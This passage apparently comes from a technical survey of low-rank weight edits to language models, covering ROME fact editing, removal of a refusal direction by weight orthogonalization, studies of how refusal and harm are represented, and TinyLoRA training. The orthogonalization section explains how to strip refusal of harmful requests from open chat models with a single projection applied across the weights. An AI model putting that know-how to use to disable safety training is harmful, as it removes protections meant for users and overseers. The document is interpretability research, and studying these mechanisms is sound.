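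Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on common keys. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated entries, with an average square of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. For k* = (2, 1), the formula gives a read direction proportional to (0.5, 1). An ordinary key (2, 0) then receives 0.5 of the shift that k* receives, compared with 0.8 if the read direction were k* itself. The rarer key (0, 1) receives 0.5 instead of 0.2, but the average square of this fraction over all keys falls from 0.68 to 0.5.

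Unlike a steering vector, ROME depends on the factor aᵀx, which must be large for one subject and close to zero for everything else.

W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or 10.24 million weights. The update takes only 8,000 numbers to specify, but it is dense, normally changing every weight in W. Across the whole model the edit is still sparse, since W holds about 0.7 per cent of the weights and the rest stay unchanged.

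### The original tests

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. Each comes with reworded prompts and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not change. The table gives their results for 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL. Efficacy is the percentage of edits that made the new object more probable than the old one, and the paraphrase score measures this on the reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct object was still more probable than the new one.

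| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one MLP matrix | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that generalised to new wordings while mostly leaving similar subjects alone. The results were similar for GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. ROME scored 99.9 on the edited prompt, 99.1 on paraphrases and 78.9 on neighbourhood prompts, where fine-tuning scored only 10.3. These scores are lenient because they only compare the probabilities of two answers, but ROME's margins were wide. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the original's by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 on paraphrases.

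Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

A rank-one update to a single matrix can change a fact, even across different wordings. But this doesn't show that ordinary training would find such an update, because the formula sets the rank and gradient descent chose only v*. Fine-tuning in the table worked towards the same new answers but found solutions that behaved differently. The results also don't show that low rank makes edits more precise, since ROME also used the Wikipedia statistics and the random prefixes, and edited a different layer. A later section covers whether training can succeed when it has very few numbers to adjust.

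### How narrow the edit is

Even a successful edit doesn't change everything a person would infer from the new fact. Meng and colleagues note that an edit works in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit.

The edit also depends on the subject's name, because k* comes from the name's last token. CounterFact's paraphrases reword the prompt but keep the name. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested what happens when the subject changes too. They applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, treating an action as the subject. One edit makes the model describe cheating on an exam as a sign of "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The table shows how often, on average, the new judgement became the model's top answer across 1,200 edits drawn from four ethical theories.

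| Prompt | ROME | Low-rank adapter | Fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Verb reworded ("cheating exemplifies") | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Action reworded ("bending the rules during an exam") | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

ROME made nearly every requested edit, but most of them failed when a different phrase described the same action. The formula would lead us to expect this, because a new phrase produces a new key, and the read direction fits only the old key. The edit changed the model's response to a phrase more than its view of cheating. Ripa and Davies suggest that the adapter did better because moral judgements are spread more widely across the weights than facts are. They may be right, but the difference in keys would explain ROME's result on its own.

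The edits that remove a refusal direction, described in the next section, must instead work on any harmful request, so they cannot depend on detecting one subject.

### Damage to other knowledge

Barez and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT, its successor for inserting many facts at once, had substantial side effects that newer editors have largely reduced. One of these editors, AlphaEdit, restricts the read directions to those orthogonal to the keys of preserved knowledge.

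The damage from ROME depends on the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity on Wikipedia text after single edits. In GPT-2 XL, it rose from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases it exceeded a million, so one rank-one update had ruined the model. In a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights, it rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause in a setting where they knew every fact. They invented 2,048 entities, arranged them in three separate rings, and trained a two-layer transformer on facts such as which entity comes two places after another. The model's activations also formed rings, and the model could combine or reverse facts to answer questions it had not seen in training.

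Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to make the model give a wrong neighbour for one entity. When the new answer was one place from the right one, accuracy on other facts fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places it fell by about 67 points, and at three by 75 or more. Moving the answer further also distorted the rings of activations more. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these corrective edits, the distortion accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss.

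A two-layer model that stores little besides three rings may be unusually fragile. Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B when they changed the order of the months: larger errors did more harm to the model's reasoning. But they made 36 edits in sequence with MEMIT, so the test does not show that one rank-one edit causes such damage in a large model.

### Whether the old fact survives

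Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME mostly suppresses the old fact rather than replacing it. They trained a single mask, which sets chosen weights in the edited matrix to zero, to make models prefer the original answer again after any of 3,000 different edits. They then tested it on 1,700 edits that were not used in training. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10 per cent of the matrix restored the preference for the original answer in 82 per cent of the new cases. The mask did so in 79 per cent of cases in the Llama model and 68 per cent in a Qwen model, where it removed 15 per cent of the weights.

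The mask could not have contained the original answers to the unseen edits, so the models must still have stored them. The result also shows that a dense edit can depend heavily on a minority of its entries. When the mask was applied during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

According to Holmov and colleagues, the edited matrix writes an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers respond to it so strongly that the new answer far outweighs the original. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer rose 35-fold. The average probability of the edited answer was 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. In the Llama model, the edited layer's signal grew only modestly, and the effect appeared later, in the attention layers.

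Other work partly supports this account. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a model that correctly answered that Elon Musk was born in South Africa showed the first sign of that answer at layer 39. After a ROME edit changed the answer to Germany, Germany was already the leading candidate at layer 24. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also found that attention layers in the middle and later parts of a model contribute most of the shift towards the new answer. But it found similar patterns after ordinary fine-tuning and when the prompt supplied the new fact, so attention's large role is not specific to rank-one edits.

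### Traces in the weights

A strong rank-one update to a single matrix is also easy to find. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked with the edited model, without the original weights. They split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition and removed the strongest, which they expected to contain the edit.

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece was nearly parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing it restored the model's original next word for 87 per cent of 310 edits, and removing eleven pieces raised this to 94.5 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, where the similarity was 0.20, removing one piece reversed about 5 per cent of the edits and removing fifteen reversed 80 per cent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the method reversed at most 63 per cent of the edits. The method can be used without knowing the edited fact, but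 it also discards whatever the original matrix stored in those pieces.

Youssef and colleagues could also recover the new answer from the edited matrix. They trained other weights in the same layer to make the model output that answer when given a fixed, meaningless input. After training on 600 edits, the method recovered the correct answer for 91 to 99 per cent of new ROME edits, depending on the model. For types of relation not included in training, accuracy was between 87 and nearly 100 per cent.

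The read direction reveals which subject was edited. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the weights before and after editing and matched the difference against a list of possible subjects. This works because k* depends mostly on the subject rather than the rest of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, they recovered more than 99 per cent of the edited subjects. An edit meant to remove private information about someone could therefore reveal who that person is. They propose hiding the subject by adding decoys to the update.

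Editing N facts one after another with ROME adds N rank-one updates, so the total change can have rank N. Undoing chosen edits while keeping the others is harder than undoing a single edit, and *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Whether the fact was stored there

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their claim that middle MLP layers store facts. Their edits generalised best at about the layers that causal tracing had identified. But an edit might work equally well in places where the fact was never stored.

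If edits work by replacing stored facts, they should work best at the layers where tracing finds those facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and then editing each at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

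ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Success varied so little between layers that tracing had little variation to explain, so the low correlation alone is weak evidence. But they found much the same with other measures of success, including paraphrase scores, and with other editing methods. The high success rate is also a problem for the original claim, because edits worked even at layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so.

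Rank-one edits do not require an MLP. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that has neither MLP nor attention layers. Edits worked in any of three matrices, over a range of early and middle layers. But edits to two of the matrices generalised worse in late layers, and edits to the third generalised poorly in early ones.

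Causal tracing may still correctly identify where a model carries information. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, which is also where ROME works best. They object to treating a successful edit as confirmation of where a fact is stored, because an edit may override the fact somewhere else.

The same problem arises for broader behaviours. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier research had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding steering vectors at those heads made the model more truthful, while adding them at 16 random heads had much less effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

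Wang and Veitch then trained the best rank-one update they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now did as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched an update that could use all the heads. Of the 24 heads they tried individually, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the method of calculating the steering vectors suited them better. A random control can therefore mislead if the intervention is badly tuned for the random locations.

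## Removing a refusal direction from the weights

Like ROME, weight orthogonalization is an edit that researchers calculate with a formula, but it changes a model's responses to a whole class of requests rather than its output about one subject. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found that in many open models this behaviour depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream. Researchers can remove that direction from the weights to test how the model represents refusal.

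### The projection

Let r be a direction of length one in the residual stream, and let W be a matrix whose output goes into the stream. The edit replaces W with

```
W′ = W − r rᵀW
```

For an input t, the original matrix W outputs Wt. The edit subtracts this output's component along r, which is (rᵀWt)r. Since rᵀr = 1, we get rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the output of the edited matrix W′ has no component along r.

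The change can also be written as −r(Wᵀr)ᵀ, which has the form b aᵀ and so has rank one. The write direction is r, up to sign, and the read direction is Wᵀr, a weighted sum of the rows of W. Neither is likely to contain exact zeros, so the edit changes nearly every weight in the matrix, but only slightly. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, an average direction accounts for 1/4,096 of a matrix's total squared weight. Unless W writes unusually strongly along r, the update's Frobenius norm is only about 1/64 of W's.

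A two-dimensional example has r = (0.6, 0.8):

```
W  =   1   2        r rᵀW  =   1.8   1.2        W′  =   −0.8    0.8
       3   1                   2.4   1.6                 0.6   −0.6
```

All four weights change. Each column of W′ is a multiple of (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to r. For the input (1, 0), the output changes from (1, 3) to (−0.8, 0.6). For the input (2, −3), the output stays at (−4, 3) because it has no component along r.

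The edit's read direction comes from the matrix itself, unlike ROME's, so the edit affects any input for which the matrix's output would have had a component along r.

### Why the edit equals directional ablation

Arditi and colleagues edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, because any they left unedited could still write along r. These are the embedding matrix (which supplies each token's first vector), the positional embedding matrix if there is one, and the output matrices of all attention and MLP layers. They apply the same projection to any biases in those outputs. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, this means editing 65 matrices. They leave matrices that only read from the stream unchanged.

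The result is identical to applying directional ablation to every activation in the stream. Suppose the stream x has no such component when a layer adds Wt to it. Ablating the sum gives

```
(I − r rᵀ)(x + Wt)  =  x − r(rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t  =  x + W′t
```

The middle term disappears because rᵀx = 0. The edited embedding matrix makes this true at the start, and each edited layer keeps it true for the next. In the example above, if x = (4, −3), which is perpendicular to r, and t = (1, 0), the original layer produces (4, −3) + (1, 3) = (5, 0). Its component along r is 3, and subtracting 3r leaves (3.2, −2.4). The edited layer produces (4, −3) + (−0.8, 0.6), which is also (3.2, −2.4).

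All 65 updates share one write direction, unlike the components of the rank-one adapter that Ward and colleagues trained, so placing them side by side would give one very wide matrix that still has rank one. The edit directly changes activations only along r, but the edited model's activations also differ from the original's in other directions, because later layers take the altered stream as input and can change what they write.

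### Effects on refusal and other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using a separate direction for each. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

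An edited Llama 3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the edit does not simply block the wording of refusals. When asked which of five requests it should reject, the edited model chose the same three as the original, although its reasons no longer made sense. These are single examples, but they suggest that some information about which requests to refuse survives the edit.

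The refusal direction also seems to exist before a model learns to refuse. For four models, Arditi and colleagues compared the chat version with the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. In both versions, harmful prompts produced activations along the chat model's refusal direction, and harmless prompts did not. Refusal training may therefore have connected an existing representation to a new response, and making that connection might need only a simple update. The experiment doesn't show that the update was simple, because the researchers edited finished models and did not examine how training had changed the weights.

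Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. The table shows the change in accuracy across the 13 models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average change | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −3.2 | −5.9 |

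Qwen 7B had the largest drops on both MMLU and GSM8K, so the edit's side effects varied by model. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark on which all 13 models got worse. Many of its questions involve conspiracy theories or stereotypes. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model suggested motives for the lie. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model challenges dubious questions as well as whether it refuses harmful ones.

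Subtracting a constant vector along the same direction did more damage than the projection. On text that Llama 3 8B generated, the projection raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. The other 12 models showed the same pattern. Harmless prompts have little activation along the direction, so the projection, which scales with aᵀx, barely changes them. Subtraction lacks this factor and shifts them as far as it shifts harmful prompts. Attempts to edit misalignment out of weights, covered in a later section, have worked less well.

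### Reducing mistaken refusals

The same projection can make a model more useful without removing its safety training. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, looked for a direction specific to these false refusals. The first direction they found overlapped with the one for true refusals, and removing it also weakened refusals of harmful requests.

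They therefore subtracted the overlap before editing the model. If v is the true-refusal direction, with length one, and w is the false-refusal vector, the corrected vector is

```
w′ = w − λ v vᵀw
```

The coefficient λ sets how much of the overlap to subtract, which determines the direction of w′. The edit then removes that direction completely, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 1, w′ is orthogonal to v, so removing it leaves every activation's component along v unchanged.

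For example, let v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), and consider an activation that lies along v. Removing w (λ = 0) leaves 64 per cent of the activation's component along v. With λ = 0.5, w′ is (0.3, 0.8), and removing its direction leaves 88 per cent. With λ = 1, the whole component remains.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested full subtraction on five models. The table gives the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking requests each model answered, then its MMLU accuracy, both before and after the edit. They obtained the false-refusal vectors using other prompts from OR-Bench-Hard and none from XSTest.

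| Model | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hard subset | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

The models still refused at least 93 per cent of harmful requests. The gains were generally smaller on XSTest, and two models did slightly worse than before on a third set of harmless questions, so the direction captures only some false refusals.

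Lowering λ makes a model more permissive. At λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8, it answered but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave instructions without a warning. Wang, Hu and colleagues varied λ in four models, and in three of them lower values also noticeably weakened refusals of harmful requests. The effect was much smaller in Llama 2 13B, which suggests that its directions for refusing harmless and harmful requests overlapped less from the start.

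The TruthfulQA effect also appeared in reverse. Adding the true-refusal vector to Llama 2 7B along with the edit raised one TruthfulQA score from 45.3 to as much as 64.6. The model had become more inclined to avoid answering, which tends to raise scores on this benchmark.

### Whether the direction represents refusal or harm

Arditi and colleagues note that their "refusal direction" might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could represent either refusal or harm.

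Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, separated refusal from harmfulness by including benign prompts that the model wrongly refused. In Gemma 2 9B, they first took the difference between average activations on harmful prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered. Over 100 small random samples, the resulting directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference direction from a much larger dataset. When they replaced the harmful prompts with the wrongly refused benign ones, the mean similarity to the same reference was only about 0.10.

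The first difference in averages is the sum of two others:

```
refused harmful − answered benign
    =  (refused harmful − refused benign)  +  (refused benign − answered benign)
```

Only the harmfulness of the prompts changes in the first bracket, and only the model's response changes in the second. If the stable direction represented refusal alone, it should resemble the second bracket, but their similarity is only 0.10. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because repeated estimates of the second bracket had a similarity of 0.77 with each other.

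The refusal direction doesn't seem to represent harmfulness alone. Joad and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, and the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.47 with the harmful-versus-benign direction. Refused prompts may be more blatantly harmful than answered ones, which would account for part of this difference. The separation was also weaker on XSTest, where the direction from wrongly refused prompts had a similarity of 0.39 with the harmful-versus-benign direction.

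*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of two representations. In three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, activations at the end of the user's request mainly reflected whether it was harmful, and activations a few tokens later mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2 the two directions had a similarity of about 0.1, yet adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests.

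To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues described a harmless request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm. They told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted the answer towards "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally kept the answer at "No", which also sounds like a refusal. The two directions had the same effect in ordinary conversation but opposite effects here, so they cannot be two estimates of one feature.

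Two later studies found a similar separation in other kinds of model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the signal separating harmful from harmless requests peaked in the middle layers. The change in activations that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers, and its similarity to the harm direction never exceeded 0.10.

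### Many directions with nearly the same effect

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of prompt, including requests for dangerous help, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. Directions for different categories typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions calculated from repeated samples of the same category had a similarity of about 0.95 or higher, so the categories do have different directions.

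Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect. At high strength, with few exceptions, the models refused nearly all prompts, harmful or benign. Refusal rates this high would hide differences between the directions, but results at lower strengths also suggest that they share a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. In Gemma, adding the direction for questions about the model as a person made it refuse 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of benign ones. The direction for help with crimes, at half the strength, made it refuse 98 per cent and 66 per cent.

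The style of the refusals varied more. With the first of those directions, Gemma always cited its limitations as an AI, whereas with the second it usually cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, where both directions mostly produced refusals about safety.

Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Those refusals must have depended partly on something other than that direction.

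A simplified model of the refusal decision shows how adding a direction and removing it can give such different results. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for harm and one for missing information, and a later layer causes a refusal whenever their sum exceeds 1.

| Prompt | Activation | Sum | Sum without the harm coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 0) | 2, refused | 0, answered |
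| Incomplete | (0, 2) | 2, refused | 2, refused |
| Ordinary | (0, 0) | 0, answered | 0, answered |

Adding either (2, 0) or (0, 2) to the ordinary prompt causes a refusal, although the two directions are perpendicular. This only shows that each direction increases the sum, as many directions do. Removing the harm coordinate stops all refusals of harmful prompts but doesn't affect refusals of other prompts. One direction can therefore control refusal for a whole class of prompts even if it isn't the only way the model represents a reason to refuse.

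A behaviour can also depend on several steps in sequence. If the model first detects harm and a later layer turns this into a refusal, removing the later signal stops the refusal but leaves the detection in place. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar after ordinary fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed.

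### How many dimensions refusal needs

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with no negative coefficients. In the small model above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) define such a cone, because any mixture of them raises the sum. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. They also warn that intervening on one direction can affect another at right angles to it, because removing the first can change what later layers write along the second. Low cosine similarity alone therefore does not prove that two mechanisms are separate.

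Controlling refusal may take fewer than five dimensions, even when a five-dimensional cone exists. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can reliably cause and suppress it and further directions add little. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, refusals that came from safety training met this standard. Several different directions worked about equally well, so no particular one was required.

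They also studied refusals caused by a prompt that told the model to decline every request, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction had little effect on these refusals. They also could not reliably control these refusals using up to five directions derived from refusals of harmless questions. Removing those directions left the refusals largely in place in Llama and made the text incoherent in Qwen. The finding of Arditi and colleagues therefore holds for refusals of harmful requests, at least in these two models, but does not extend to refusal in general.

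## Training with very few adjustable numbers

Researchers can fix only the form of an update and let training find the values, instead of calculating the update with a formula. If a model improves when training can adjust only a handful of numbers, a small change is enough for that improvement. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems and reinforcement learning.

### How TinyLoRA works

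Even a rank-one adapter trains separate read and write directions for every matrix it adapts. TinyLoRA, a method from Morris and colleagues, instead takes its directions from the original model and trains only how to combine them.

1. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest pieces of W's singular value decomposition. U holds their write directions, V their read directions and Σ their strengths. All three stay frozen.
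2. A 2 by 2 matrix R goes between them, which makes the update UΣRVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of R directly.
3. TinyLoRA instead builds R from fixed random 2 by 2 matrices P₁ to Pᵤ and trains only the u numbers that multiply them:

```
W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ
```

4. Several matrices in the model share the same trained vector v. If they all share it and u is one, the whole adapter has a single trained number.

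When v is zero, the model is unchanged. A small example shows why even one trained number can change every weight in a matrix:

```
Write directions:   (2, 2, 1)/3   and   (−2, 1, 2)/3
Read directions:    (1, 2, 2)/3   and   (2, 1, −2)/3
Strengths:          18 and 9

P  =    1   1          UΣPVᵀ  =     6    12    12
       −1   2                      15    12    −6
                                   12     6   −12
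```

If training sets v to 0.01, the nine weights change by 0.06, 0.12, 0.12, 0.15 and so on. The update has rank two, and v only scales it. In a real model's weight matrix, each entry of the update is a sum of four products, one for each entry of R. This sum is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every weight changes. Rounding may erase the smallest changes when the weights are stored.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, and these 196 matrices hold most of the model's 7.6 billion weights. If 13 trained numbers adapt all of them, each number is shared by about 15 matrices on average, or more if a matrix uses several numbers.

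### Results on mathematics

Morris and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An answer earned a reward only if its final result was correct. For comparison, they also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

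| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained numbers.

In a separate experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on 8,523 harder problems, again with GRPO, and tested it on six benchmarks. They took the results for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from an earlier study.

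| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. But nearly two thirds of the gain from training 13 numbers came from AIME and AMC, two competitions with only a few dozen problems each.

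The untrained model scored 76 per cent on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2 per cent in the second. The gap is presumably due to differences in prompting and scoring, so a better prompt might have produced much of the first experiment's 15-point gain without any training.

This would fit Morris and colleagues' suggestion that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only needs to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) offers some support, although Chaudhry used a much larger adapter, of rank 64, to train Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98 of them at least once, and GRPO did not increase this number. GRPO did make the model more reliable, raising the success rate of a single sampled attempt over the full test set from 42.5 per cent to between 70 and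 77 per cent.

Part of that increase may come from formatting. When Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating an answer in the right form, whether or not it was correct, the success rate still rose to 60.3 per cent. But GRPO with the correctness reward improved more than the model's formatting. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, it raised accuracy from 67.3 per cent to between 74 and 79, while the format reward lowered accuracy to 63.7.

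### Searching the same space without gradients

With so few numbers to set, a search can test candidate values directly. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, did this for TinyLoRA with Bayesian optimisation. They set the trained numbers, counted how many of 256 problems the model solved, and fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of untried values. They used these predictions to choose which values to try next. They compared this search with GRPO on ten models, in 2,098 training runs. Each weight matrix had its own random P matrices, but all the weight matrices shared one trained vector.

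With four numbers or fewer, the search matched or beat GRPO with about 30 per cent as much computation. Its advantage faded at eight numbers, and with 256 it trailed GRPO by 4.7 points on MATH-500 in two Qwen models. The table shows how many points each method added to the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of the model above.

| Trained numbers | GRPO | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
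| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

An ordinary adapter with 81 million trained numbers added 28.5 points, so four numbers gave about a third of what was possible.

Other models improved much less. Training four numbers or fewer with GRPO gained at most 1.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and Bayesian optimisation did about as well. Since two very different methods gained so little, there were probably no large gains to find in the space they searched. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen to reach the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five, so the most striking TinyLoRA results depend partly on the use of Qwen. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training.

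### Why supervised fine-tuning did worse

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in terms of information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so k sampled answers to a problem supply at most k bits about what earns a reward. The answers contain far more information, but features that don't affect the reward cancel out over many samples. A written solution has no labels to show which of its features matter. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has to learn incidental wording along with how to solve the problem, and a tiny adapter may not have room for both.

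A simple count of bits can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also provides far more information than the adapter can store. Four answers to each of 7,500 problems, over three passes through the data, supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, whereas 13 numbers of 16 bits hold 208. Reinforcement learning can therefore succeed only if most of the rewards reinforce the same change. The Bayesian search suggests that finding such a change takes little information, at least in Qwen, since each trial returns one count between 0 and 256, or about eight bits.

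In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter stores when trained with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition with each method, and both reached about 94 per cent accuracy. They then measured how much better each adapter predicted the answers to its training sums than to comparable new sums, and subtracted the difference found in adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and GRPO stored about 57.

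Another task used secret two-digit codes that the model could learn only by memorising them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in the codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so was rarely rewarded. In the addition task, the model often produced the right answer without help, and each rewarded sample then reinforced the whole answer. The one-bit limit therefore applies mainly to answers the model would not otherwise give.

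These measurements support the claim that supervised fine-tuning stores more incidental detail. They don't show that this detail displaces useful learning in a tiny adapter, because the adapter here had 2.2 million trained numbers and plenty of spare capacity.

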